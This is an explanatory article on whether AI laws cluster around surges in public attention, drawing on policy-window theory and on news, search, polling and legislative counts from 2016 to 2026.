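# Timing of AI legislation relative to surges and lulls in public attention

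## What is a policy window, and why might public attention decide when laws pass?

Legislatures in many countries have passed laws on artificial intelligence (AI) since the late 2010s. Over the same period, public interest in AI has come in surges, the best known of which followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers who study the timing of AI legislation ask whether laws cluster around these surges, and whether laws passed during them are better or worse designed than those passed when few people are watching.

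A surge here means one or more consecutive months when a measure of attention (news stories, web searches, answers to polls) is well above its own trend, by default more than two standard deviations. In a lull, attention is at or below trend. Months in between count as neither. We compare attention with its trend because interest in AI has grown so much that a quiet month now can easily bring more coverage than a busy one did years ago.

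A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, so that a law can pass. The idea is central to how political scientists explain when laws pass, and it comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* drew on health and transport policy in the US federal government.

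### How a window opens and closes

Kingdon thought that the steps of policymaking happen in any order, and often separately, rather than in a tidy sequence where officials notice a problem, the civil service works out the options and a minister picks the best one. He took this idea from the "garbage can" model of organisations, which Cohen, March and Olsen published in 1972. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) recounts that in this model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon turned the model into three "streams" that run through a political system at the same time, and scholars now call the result the multiple streams framework.

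The problem stream consists of the conditions that compete for policymakers' attention, and officials can seriously consider only a fraction of them. Statistics, feedback from existing programmes or a sudden disaster can draw attention to a problem, but Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that a problem's importance is only loosely related to how much attention it gets. Even a major event may not hold attention for long unless it reinforces a worry that people already had.

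Proposals develop in the policy stream, which moves more slowly. Researchers, legislative staff, planners and interest-group analysts circulate drafts, hold hearings, test ideas on one another and rewrite them, a process Kingdon called "softening". The drafts that survive tend to be technically workable, tolerable in cost and consistent with the specialists' values, and to have some chance of being accepted by the public and elected politicians. Finally, the politics stream contains the national mood, pressure from organised groups and the balance of power between parties. It sometimes shifts because the same politicians change their minds, but often a shift takes an election.

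When the three streams meet, someone still has to join them, which Kingdon called coupling. This is done by policy entrepreneurs, the politicians, officials or campaigners who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", in Kingdon's words, until they can attach a solution to a problem. *Policy Windows*, citing Brunner (2008), reports that Kingdon compared the policy window to the launch window of a space flight. A crew that misses it has to wait for the next alignment.

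The Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, summarizes Kingdon's reasons why policy windows close: the problem seems fixed, people conclude that nothing will come of the effort, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single alternative emerges. According to Cairney and Zahariadis, most windows close before anyone uses them.

Successful agenda-setting requires at least two of the three elements, according to Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process*. But getting a subject onto the agenda is easier than passing a law about it, and Kingdon built the framework to explain agenda-setting. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, treats its use for decisions, implementation and the ending of policies as later extensions. A surge of attention to AI that produces forty bills would therefore count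 as successful agenda-setting even if none of them became law.

If Kingdon was right, public attention alone would not be enough to pass AI laws. In a surge of attention, a country that already had a worked-out draft would legislate, while a country without one would produce hearings, speeches and perhaps a task force. The texts that passed would also predate the surge. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) argues that it is too late to start producing a solution once attention has suddenly shifted to a problem.

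When a major bill looks likely to pass, participants rush to add their favourite provisions, a habit that Cairney and Zahariadis associate with the American system in particular. So the typical AI bill to come out of a surge in public attention might be one written beforehand, with a section added after the surge began.

Kingdon's framework complicates the link between attention and law in two ways. A change of government can open a window without a surge in attention, so AI laws could also pass during a lull. Causation can also run from policy to attention. Cairney and Zahariadis draw from Kingdon the point that attention to a problem may rise and stay high only when policymakers know a solution exists. A finished AI bill may therefore help create a surge in attention that later seems to have led to the bill.

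### Why attention rises and why it fades

Kingdon's framework depends on shifts in attention but explains less about how they happen. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) had already argued that American concern about most domestic problems follows a regular cycle of interest and boredom more closely than it follows the problems themselves. He called this five-stage pattern the issue-attention cycle.

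In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and alarms some experts but not the public. Downs thought conditions were usually worse at this stage than later, when people noticed. In the second stage, the public discovers the problem with alarm and feels what he called "euphoric enthusiasm" about fixing it quickly. In the third, people gradually realise that a solution would take a lot of money and, worse, that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them, as smog comes from cars. Interest then declines because some people are discouraged, some feel threatened and some are bored, and because another issue is usually entering its second stage. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals.

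That last stage differs from the first because governments may have set up institutions in the meantime, and Downs expected these to last longer than the public attention that led to them. His example was the US Office of Economic Opportunity, which was created for the War on Poverty and still ran many programmes in 1972, though with less money than he thought the task needed. The example held up imperfectly, since Congress replaced the office with a successor agency a few years later.

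Downs thought the cycle applied only to some problems, which tend to hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and have nothing intrinsically exciting about them. AI fits the first two conditions fairly well. The people harmed by a faulty welfare algorithm or a faked sexual image are few compared with those who benefit from AI products, including users and the companies that sell them. AI does not seem to fit the third condition, because new systems keep arriving and making news, which gives people a reason to pay attention again that they never had with poverty or bad bus services. If Downs's reasoning holds, attention to AI should surge repeatedly instead of rising once and then going through one long decline.

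Downs's article is less helpful on when laws pass. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) pointed out that he never made clear whether governments act before or after the public realises what solving the problem would take. The order matters because if a legislature acts first, it will already have set up agencies and programmes by the time people have second thoughts, and agencies don't close on their own when enthusiasm fades.

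Peters and Hogwood also coded 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982, and compared the peaks with Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern. In four it peaked in the following decade, and in one, social welfare, in the decade before. The pattern is weaker for new organisations alone, where activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in five areas, later in four and earlier in three.

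In areas with a peak in the middle of the period, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak than before it, which supports Downs on institutional survival. Much of the later activity replaced existing organisations. Peters and Hogwood attributed this partly to governments inevitably making mistakes when they do a great deal in a short time, and then having to correct them.

This is decent evidence that governments tend to act during periods of public concern or after them, but it is nearly useless for measuring the lags that matter in AI. A single decade covers the whole period from the first serious AI bills to the present, and creating an agency is not quite the same as passing a law.

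### Focusing events, and crises that do not end

Downs was vague about what triggers alarmed discovery, citing "some dramatic series of events" or other reasons. Kingdon called this kind of trigger a focusing event, and the political scientist Thomas Birkland later gave the term a definition that researchers could apply. In his definition, as set out in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it harms a definable place or community or reveals that such harm could occur. Policymakers and the public learn of it "virtually simultaneously".

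The word "potential" is included because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will attract. Many disasters lead to no policy change. School shootings in the United States repeatedly rise to the top of the political agenda but lead to little legislation, partly because rival groups fill the debate with competing accounts of the problem.

ChatGPT's release only partly fits the definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, and legislators learned of it when everyone else did. But it harmed no particular community, and at most it revealed possible harms. A wave of faked nude images of pupils at one school fits the definition much better, although far fewer people hear of it. The largest surge in public attention to AI may therefore not have begun with a focusing event in the strict sense, so expectations based on oil spills and plane crashes need checking before they are applied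 to it.

DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, including Birkland, faced a similar difficulty with COVID-19. Experts had expected a pandemic, officials knew of the virus before the public did, and the harm was global, so it did not meet the definition of a focusing event. Yet it took over the US congressional agenda as if it were one. The researchers therefore sorted crises by how fast the signs of trouble accumulate and how long the trouble lasts.

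A crisis that builds slowly and lasts, as avian influenza did, gives legislators time to prepare. A fast, short crisis, such as the 2003 SARS outbreak, is the classic focusing event, and it fades before governments learn much from it. A fast, long crisis opens several policy windows one after another. The early laws mostly provide relief, and deeper reform comes later, if at all. DeLeo and colleagues wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic, so their expectation that reform would follow was a forecast.

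Before late 2022, AI resembled the slow and lingering kind of issue. Since then it has looked more like the fast and long kind, a shift the scheme allows. If this reading is right, the first AI laws passed during a surge of attention would be patches for whatever harm is in the news, and lawmakers would have later chances to do more.

### Long stability, broken by bursts

In their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones observed that policy changes little most of the time. They described long stability interrupted by change as "punctuated equilibrium", a term from evolutionary biology. For long periods, a small circle of officials, experts and firms manages a subject out of public view and shares a mostly favourable image of it. Change comes when critics establish a different image and take the subject to a different venue, such as a court,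 another committee or another level of government. Each new participant attracts others, so the change reinforces itself. Tobacco, for example, was once seen as a valued source of jobs and tax revenue, and later as an epidemic.

A second part of the explanation is friction. Legislatures have rules, vetoes and limited time, and defenders of an existing policy resist change, so pressure builds without visible effect and then produces a large change at once. In *Policy Competition and Friction*, Baumgartner argues that the amount of friction varies. It is highest where incumbents are both powerful and resistant, and change may be smoother where they are less powerful or less resistant.

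In the early years, there were few AI-specific rules for anyone to defend, which should have made legislating easier. But AI also touches privacy, copyright, product safety and employment, where incumbents are long established and powerful. One would therefore expect small laws to pass quickly on subjects where no incumbent had a stake, such as sexual deepfakes, and large laws to pass slowly where incumbents did. Once a large law passes, its new agency and the firms that have paid to comply will defend it, so its design, including its mistakes, should be hard to change.

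### Where the expectations collide

The accounts overlap enough that people often cite them together, and on some points they cannot all be right about AI.

These theories differ on how old the text of a law should be. In Kingdon's account, policy entrepreneurs pass drafts written before the surge in attention. In Birkland's account, a focusing event exposes a specific failure, so a law that responds to it should contain something nobody had written down before. Baumgartner and Jones's account also implies new text, because a burst replaces the old image of the subject. A researcher can check this by comparing each provision of the final law with drafts from before the surge.

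The accounts also differ on speed. If euphoria drives legislation, laws should pass within months, before anyone has worked out their drawbacks. If friction slows it, a vote could come two or three years after the surge that prompted it, when attention may have faded. This is probably the conflict most likely to mislead, because in a simple count of laws by month, such a law would look like evidence against the influence of attention.

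Downs expected institutions to survive with less support after attention fades, while Baumgartner and Jones expected a new period of stability. In Kingdon's framework, the window closes and unfinished proposals wait again, though the work on long crises suggests that further windows can open. In these simple forms, none of these accounts easily explains why a legislature would weaken its own law a year after passing it. Explaining that requires a separate argument about the power of business when the public is not paying attention.

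### Four dates for one law

Much of the apparent disagreement depends on what "when a law passes" means, because a single law has at least four dates. The first formal text is the earliest official draft that contains the rule in question. The decisive vote settles whether the measure will pass. Signature makes it law. The application date is the day its duties become binding, which can be years later.

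The stages of a law can be years apart, as the European Union's AI Act shows. The European Commission published its proposal in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The European Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, the presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed it in June 2024, and its first prohibitions applied from February 2025. Researchers can correctly classify the Act as coming before the ChatGPT surge if they sort laws by first text, or after it if they sort by vote.

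A bill's introduction date can also be misleading. DeLeo and colleagues list the introduction and enactment dates of eleven COVID-19 laws that the US Congress enacted between March and August 2020. Six became law within two weeks of introduction. But the CARES Act, the two-trillion-dollar relief package, has an introduction date of 24 January 2019, eleven months before doctors in China identified the disease, because Congress put the relief provisions into an unrelated bill that was already under way. A program that collected introduction dates would wrongly date those provisions to before the pandemic. This is why, as noted above, a first text must contain the rule in question and not just share the bill number.

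The date of a bill's first text shows whether attention makes governments start legislating, and the date of the vote shows whether it gets a measure passed. Signature dates depend on the choice of a president or governor, and often on a constitutional deadline, so they cluster for reasons unrelated to the news. The date a law starts to apply reveals little about attention that day, but opponents have their best chance to delay the law between its signing and that date.

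### Seeing windows only after the fact

The most serious complaint about window theory is that it can explain anything. Researchers too often infer that a window was open from the fact that a law passed, which makes the claim that laws pass when windows open impossible to disprove. The framework also allows for unused windows, so when a surge in attention produces no law, researchers can say that the window closed early. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who are sympathetic to the framework, report the criticism that studies have lacked rigour and have failed to define and measure its key concepts consistently.

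Attention data can introduce the same circularity, because newspapers cover legislation. If a parliament's vote on an AI bill generates a thousand stories, the month of the vote may register as a surge in attention, and the law will seem to have passed because of attention that it caused. Web search data also has this problem, but less so.

A researcher can avoid this problem by dating the surges before looking at any legislative dates. This means removing coverage of the legislation itself from the attention series where possible, fixing the threshold, and marking the surges. The researcher then adds the laws to the timeline and keeps the surges that no law followed in the count, since leaving them out would bring the problem back.

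Researchers also need to set the permitted lag between a surge and a law in advance, because with a long enough lag, almost any law will count as following a surge. Suppose a four-year period contains three surges of two months each. If laws passed at random times, one in eight would fall inside a surge. If the researcher also counts any law passed within six months after a surge, the eligible period grows to 24 of the 48 months, and half of all laws would count by chance. Evidence of clustering has to exceed this chance rate, as well as what the legislative calendar and the general growth in lawmaking would produce. Many US state legislatures, for instance, finish most of their work in the spring regardless of press coverage.

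This procedure tests only part of Kingdon's theory. It measures attention but not proposals or politics, so a surge without a law would not refute him. Recording which governments already had a formal draft at the start of each surge would make the test stricter. Kingdon's account implies that those governments should legislate sooner and more often than the rest. If they do not, that result would count against the explanation based on waiting proposals, and nobody could dismiss it by claiming afterwards that the window was never open.

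## When has public attention to AI surged and subsided?

Researchers track public attention to AI by counting news articles, tallying web searches, and polling people. Each method measures something slightly different. News outlets can cover AI heavily while readers skip the stories, and people can worry about AI for years without searching for it.

### What the measures miss

Researchers usually measure news attention to AI by counting the articles in an archive that contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence", including those that mention it only in passing. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 pieces with one of these terms. They read the pieces and judged only 74 to be about AI, so a plain count would have made the debate look about four times as large as it was.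 Passing mentions wouldn't affect the dating of surges if their share of the count stayed constant, but that share may well change once AI becomes fashionable.

Missing articles can also distort counts of news coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) began with links to 1,218,058 English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. It kept only national news outlets with a usable rating for political bias, then lost most of the remaining articles to paywalls and dead links, which left 42,853, or 3.5 per cent. This may not matter much for the paper's purpose, which was to classify the risks that journalists write about. But older links are more likely to be dead, so a monthly count based on such a sample would probably understate coverage in the earlier months.

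Google Trends has a different problem, which is that it measures relative search interest rather than the number of searches. Google calculates a term's share of all searches in a place, sets the highest share in the chosen period to 100, and scales the other shares to match. A score of 50 means half the peak share, however many searches that represents. The scores also depend on the period chosen, so a month that scores 100 in a series ending in 2021 might score 5 in one ending in 2023. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, describe search interest after ChatGPT as several orders of magnitude higher than the year before, but an index of whole numbers from 0 to 100 cannot show a difference that large.

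The choice of search term matters too. Many people who type "ChatGPT" into Google just want to open ChatGPT, so after 2022 that term partly measures use of the product.

One way around this is to combine many terms. In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) took monthly US search scores for 20 AI-related terms from January 2014 to December 2023 and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of several series that captures as much of their joint variation as possible. The first such sum, or component, captured 58.8 per cent of the variation, and they used it as their index of public interest in AI. That is fairly high for 20 terms, though terms that all became more popular over the decade would share a good deal of variation for that reason alone. A second component, with 13.1 per cent, separated the later searches about generative AI and governance from the earlier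 ones. So by 2023 people were searching for different things as well as searching more, which a single index does not show.

Rafe and Das compared their index with a Pew Research Center question on whether people had heard a lot about AI, and found a correlation of 0.57. But they had only three points in time to compare, and two unrelated series of that length would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 61 per cent of the time. The comparison therefore can't show whether the index tracks what people notice.

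Most polls are too infrequent to date a surge to a month. Our World in Data (2026) describes two repeated surveys by the polling firm YouGov as among the few sources that show trends over time. Twice a year, YouGov asks Americans whether they worry about automation of their jobs and whether robots will surpass human intelligence. A surge that lasts from February to May could still fall between two rounds.

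### Finding a surge in a rising series

To find surges as defined earlier, a researcher has to remove the trend before applying the threshold of two standard deviations. One standard deviation is roughly a typical month's distance from the trend. An invented example shows why the trend has to be removed first.

Suppose some newspapers publish AI stories for 24 months. The trend starts at 100 articles a month and rises by 20 each month, to 560. In ordinary months, the count alternates between 10 above the trend and 10 below it. In months 8 and 9, a big AI story pushes the count to 100 above the trend.

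Twenty-two months deviate from the trend by 10 articles, and two deviate by 100. The standard deviation around the trend is √((22 × 10² + 2 × 100²) ÷ 24) = √925, or about 30, so a month has to be about 61 articles above trend to qualify. Only months 8 and 9 qualify, and because they are adjacent, they count as one two-month surge.

If we leave the trend in, months 8 and 9 have 340 and 360 articles, which is about average for the whole period. The standard deviation is about 136, mostly because of growth, and the threshold is about 610 articles. No month reaches it, so the surge goes undetected. Comparing every month with the first year, as people do when they say that coverage is at record levels, is worse. The threshold falls to 398 articles, and every month from 17 to 24 passes it. The real surge still goes undetected, and eight months in which nothing unusual happened are counted as a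 surge.

In real data the trend is unknown, so researchers have to estimate it. Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, did so for nine American issues, such as abortion and guns, between 2008 and 2025. They split 210 months into three equal parts, fitted a curve with seasonal effects to each, and smoothed the result with a five-month moving average. They then applied the two-standard-deviation rule, merged peaks three months or less apart, and kept at most ten peaks per series.

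The study found 48 peaks in news articles and 40 in Google searches. The two counts differed quite a lot on some issues. Gender had five peaks in the news and one in searches, while the minimum wage had five in the news and eight in searches. Most peaks were short, with 65 of the 88 lasting a single month. The longest lasted seven months and began in May 2022, when someone leaked the draft Supreme Court ruling that would end the federal right to abortion.

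To check the peaks, they asked two chatbots to name an event for each date, and the chatbots agreed on all but three dates. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a chatbot could probably name a prominent event about guns or abortion in almost any month.

AI is not one of the nine issues, and it would be harder to handle. Coverage grew so much after 2022 that a standard deviation calculated over the whole decade would be too large for any early surge to reach the threshold. Using logarithms, which measure proportional change, or a separate standard deviation for each part of the period would help. A flexible trend also adapts to a lasting rise, so the measured surge ends after a year or two of high coverage, even if public interest has not fallen.

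### From AlphaGo to the quiet before ChatGPT

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The counts change around then, but they don't fit very well with the common view that the modern wave of interest in AI began with that match.

*A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) covers 22,230 articles published between 2006 and July 2024 on the AI pages of ten outlets, including Wired and TechCrunch. It places the first large jump in coverage in January 2016, two months before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. DeepMind announced at the end of that January that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, which might account for a little of the jump. Part of it could also come from changes in how outlets label articles, because the study counts articles that outlets filed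 under AI, and a new section or a change in tagging would look like a rise in coverage.

General newspapers show more of a gradual rise in AI coverage than a spike. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) counted articles with AI as a main subject in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from 2010 to 2024. There were very few until 2015, then a steady increase from about 2016 to a peak in 2019. The AlphaGo match may have helped start this increase, but a steady three-year rise is the kind of trend that detrending is meant to remove, so on this evidence AlphaGo is at most a possible surge.

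Coverage in the three dailies fell after 2019, with some fluctuation. In the technology outlets, coverage between the 2016 jump and ChatGPT's release was lowest in 2020. Vicsek and colleagues examined July 2021 to June 2022 and found that whether this was a quiet year depends on the comparison. It had fewer articles than 2019 but many more than the early 2010s. Relative to the trend, it was probably a lull. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act shortly before this period, when coverage was already below its 2019 peak.

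Vicsek and colleagues analysed 208 articles from that year, which don't read like the product of a boom. Most contained neither grand promises nor the language of disappointment, though disappointment was more common than grand promises. More than half mentioned shortcomings of the technology. About a quarter raised concerns about power, regulation or oversight, only five mentioned mass job losses, and very few discussed a threat to humanity's existence.

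### The ChatGPT surge

The evidence is much better for a surge after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before the release and the six months after. The average rose from 132 articles a month to 842. In their abstract they describe this as a tenfold rise, but their averages give a factor of 6.4.

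Some of the rise may come from the researchers' use of Google Search to collect articles, since it may favour recent results. They say it is hard to tell whether this affected the sample. But the rise does not seem to consist of passing mentions. The average article mentioned AI 8.8 times before the release and 11.8 times after it, which suggests that more of the later articles were actually about AI.

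The increase was smaller where journalists had already been covering AI. Output at the ten technology outlets less than tripled, from roughly 155 articles a month between January 2016 and November 2022 to a little over 400 a month from then until July 2024. At Fox News, by contrast, only about 1 per cent of the articles in the sample came from the earlier period. The size of the surge a legislator saw would therefore have depended on which outlets they followed.

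Attention was probably rising before ChatGPT's release, which then made it rise much faster. *A Longitudinal Analysis* places its second jump in November 2022, but ChatGPT was released on the last day of that month and can't explain much of the month's coverage. The paper also reports that language technology became more than three times as prominent between January and November 2022, and suggests ChatGPT as the reason, although almost all of that period came before the release. Image generators were already making news. Ryazanov and colleagues point out that DALL-E 2 and Midjourney reached wider testing in July.

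Rafe and Das tested whether the relationship between AI patents and searches changed at several milestones of 2022, including the releases of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, and found no robust break at any of them. Search interest can rise sharply without a break in that relationship, so their finding doesn't rule out a surge in public attention.

The content of the coverage changed along with its volume. Ryazanov and colleagues used a language model to label the situations that sentences describe, such as warning or being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent between the two periods. Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones. The other reader's figures were 31 and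 67.5 per cent. Fraud and other specific abuses accounted for much of the increase, and sentences about vague threats from AI in general roughly doubled.

The end of the surge is harder to date, and the common choice of mid-2023 is a convention. It follows a statement of 30 May 2023 in which researchers and company heads ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The data of Ryazanov and colleagues stop on 31 May, so they contain almost none of the reaction. The technology outlets' output fluctuated through 2023 and peaked in May 2024, then fell for two months. Even a surge that lasted only from December 2022 to May 2023 would be long by the standards of the nine issues that Conway and colleagues studied.

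The extinction statement also seems to have been less typical of AI coverage than its fame suggests. In Allaham and colleagues' sample, existential risks ranked fifth of six kinds of risk, ahead of only environmental ones. Broad effects on society ranked first, followed by legal and rights-related risks.

### Beyond the English-language press

Almost all of these series come from English-language sources, mostly in the United States. Even the sample from 27 countries contains only articles in English. The five India-based sites in the ChatGPT study published very little about AI before the release and about ten times as much after it. This suggests that the surge was at least as strong in India, but English-language sites reach only part of the Indian public.

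Evidence for other languages is patchy. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an Austrian study by Brantner and Saurwein, which found that about 40 per cent of mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came in 2018. That fits the American rise before 2019. The Swedish opinion pieces continue to October 2023, but 74 articles over more than two decades are too few to identify a surge by month. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians 14, so newspaper debate in Sweden may be a poor guide to what occupied the parties. Google Trends is little help for China, where the government blocks Google's search engine.

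This is a serious gap for a comparison between countries. Applying the American dates to Korea, Brazil or China assumes that attention rose and fell there at about the same time, and there is little evidence that it did.

### Concerned, but about other things first

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives the clearest long series on opinion, tracking the share of US adults who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

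| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern about AI rose by 14 points between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys and has hardly changed since. Pew ran the 2022 survey in December, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the next one in the summer of 2023. So the release does not appear to have worried people immediately. Concern grew during the following months of heavy and increasingly alarmed coverage, although the two surveys can't show that the coverage caused it.

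The trend is less clear in answers to other survey questions. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports on a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup in which nearly four in ten US adults said that AI does more harm than good. The figure was 31 per cent a year earlier, after two years of improving attitudes. Pew's surveys show no such improvement and little of the reversal. The wording of the questions probably explains some of the difference, because people can find AI more useful than before and still feel just as uneasy about it.

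Survey results also depend on which answers respondents can choose. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans call AI's current effect on society mixed, 35 per cent call it negative and 10 per cent call it positive. Someone could use that survey to argue that most people are undecided, or that critics outnumber supporters by more than three to one. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of polling mainly from the United States and Britain, found that awareness of AI had steadily increased but that the evidence on changes in sentiment was mixed.

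None of these questions measures salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. The standard American measure is Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem. *Government, immigration top Americans' concerns* (2026) reports that the leading answers in February 2026 were government and political leadership at 29 per cent, immigration at 20, the economy in general at 11 and inflation at 8. AI was not among them. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), based on surveys in 107 countries and areas, found that the economy, work, governance and safety were the leading concerns.

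About half of Americans are more worried than excited about AI, but far fewer would name it as the main problem facing the country. Some of the worry might be counted under other problems, since a person who fears losing a job to AI may answer "unemployment". In the Bentley-Gallup survey, nearly eight in ten respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade.

Even if AI did start to appear in the monthly answers to Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, a rise of two or three points in a single month could easily be noise, since the shares for other problems have swung by much more. The share naming immigration fell from 19 per cent in December 2025 to 10 in January 2026, then rose to 20 in February. The share naming an economic problem rose from 28 per cent in July 2026 to 38 in August, then fell to 31 in September.

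### A provisional list of surges and lulls

One of two later candidates for a surge is January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model and American technology shares fell sharply. The release was a major story for a few weeks, but the news and search series above all end before it. Pew's measure of concern was practically the same in 2024 and 2025, which is consistent with either a short surge in coverage that left opinion unchanged or no surge outside business news.

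The other candidate is autumn 2026, with its mathematical proofs and its incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Pew conducted its latest survey in June, too early to measure any effect of these events. A trend is also least certain at the end of a series, because nobody yet knows whether the last few high values are a spike or a new normal level. A moving average centred on November 2026 needs figures up to January 2027.

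None of the studies above applied the two-standard-deviation test to AI, so the following list is a judgement based on their counts.

| Period | Classification | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2016 | Possible surge | Technology outlets jump in January, before the AlphaGo match; general newspapers begin a slow climb |
| 2016 to 2019 | Rising trend | Three US dailies peak in 2019 |
| 2020 to mid-2022 | Probable lull | Lower output in the dailies and a low in the technology outlets in 2020 |
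| December 2022 to mid-2023 | Surge, with an uncertain end | Sixfold rise on 18 news sites |
| May 2024 | Possible short surge | Highest month in the technology outlets, then two months of decline |
| January 2025 | Unconfirmed | DeepSeek; no change in Pew's yearly figures |
| Autumn 2026 | Unconfirmed | Too recent to separate from the trend |

The months not listed are unclassified. They include most of 2025, which came between two famous episodes but can't be called a lull on that basis alone.

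### Does attention fall back?

After the 2019 peak, coverage in the three dailies declined for about three years but remained well above its level in the early 2010s. After ChatGPT's release, coverage in the technology outlets fluctuated but reached a new high eighteen months later. Pew's measure of concern rose once and stayed at the higher level. Attention looks more like it has risen in steps than followed the rise and fall of Downs's issue-attention cycle, although the news counts end too early to show how far coverage has fallen since 2024.

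When attention rises in steps and levels off after each one, "lull" is an awkward word, because a legislator might not notice that a month slightly below a high trend was any quieter. Legislators could be responding to the amount of attention or to a sudden change in it, and a law passed on a plateau would count as a response to attention only in the first case.

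## Do AI laws become more numerous after attention rises?

Most counts of AI lawmaking rose after the ChatGPT surge. Hearings in the US Congress multiplied within a year, and bills and state laws followed more slowly. National laws fit this pattern less well. The record year in the widest international count was 2022, which was almost over when the surge began.

### Hearings, bills and laws

The best-known counts are in the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 5 witnesses at AI-related hearings in Congress in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The number rose more than sevenfold from 2022 to 2023. Hearings are probably the quickest formal response a legislature can make, because a committee can call one at short notice without agreeing on legislative text.

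A single member of Congress can introduce a bill. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 171 AI-related bills proposed in Congress in 2023 and 221 in 2024, almost three times the 2022 figure. Congress passed four in 2024, or about one for every 55 proposed.

State legislatures passed far more, enacting one AI-related law in 2016, fewer than 10 in 2020, 49 in 2023, 131 in 2024 and 150 in 2025. An AI-related law here is generally one whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". This definition is easy to apply but very broad. For example, the 2024 total includes a Massachusetts act that authorised $1.26 billion for information technology, of which $25 million was for AI and machine learning. As with newspaper articles, some of the growth may come from passing mentions of AI.

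MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation for clients, uses its own definition of AI legislation. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports 99 laws from 634 bills in 2024 and 144 laws from 1,208 bills in 2025, so the share of bills that became law fell from 16 to 12 per cent. Of the 144 laws, 67 dealt with deepfakes and 27 imposed no duties on anyone. Only 28 placed specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI.

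A search for "artificial intelligence" in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, gives counts of 1 federal regulation in 2016, 25 in 2023, 59 in 2024 and 58 in 2025. The Executive Office of the President issued 28 of the 58, including orders telling agencies to remove rules. These orders are counted the same way as new rules, so the 2025 total does not reflect federal policy's turn against regulation that year.

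| Count | First year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at congressional AI hearings | 5 (2017) | 18 | 131 | – | 102 | Stanford HAI, 2026 edition |
| AI bills proposed in Congress | – | – | 171 | 221 | – | Stanford HAI, 2025 edition |
| State AI bills introduced | – | – | – | 634 | 1,208 | MultiState |
| State AI laws | – | – | – | 99 | 144 | MultiState |
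| State AI laws | 1 (2016) | – | 49 | 131 | 150 | Stanford HAI, 2025 edition; 2026 edition for 2025 |
| Federal AI regulations | 1 (2016) | – | 25 | 59 | 58 | Stanford HAI, 2025 edition; 2026 edition for 2016 and 2025 |
| National AI laws, 114 countries | 1 (2016) | over 40 | 30 | 40 | – | Stanford HAI, 2025 edition |
| National AI laws, G20 countries | 0 (2016) | – | – | – | 11 | Stanford HAI, 2026 edition |

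The figures for 114 countries don't fit well with the idea that attention quickly produces national laws. The number of AI laws reached a record in 2022, fell to 30 in 2023, when most of the ChatGPT surge occurred, and recovered only to 40 in 2024. ChatGPT can't explain the record, which was set almost entirely before its release. American press coverage of AI was probably in a lull for the first half of 2022. But Portugal, Russia and Belgium are among the countries with the most laws in this count, and nobody has good monthly data on attention to AI there.

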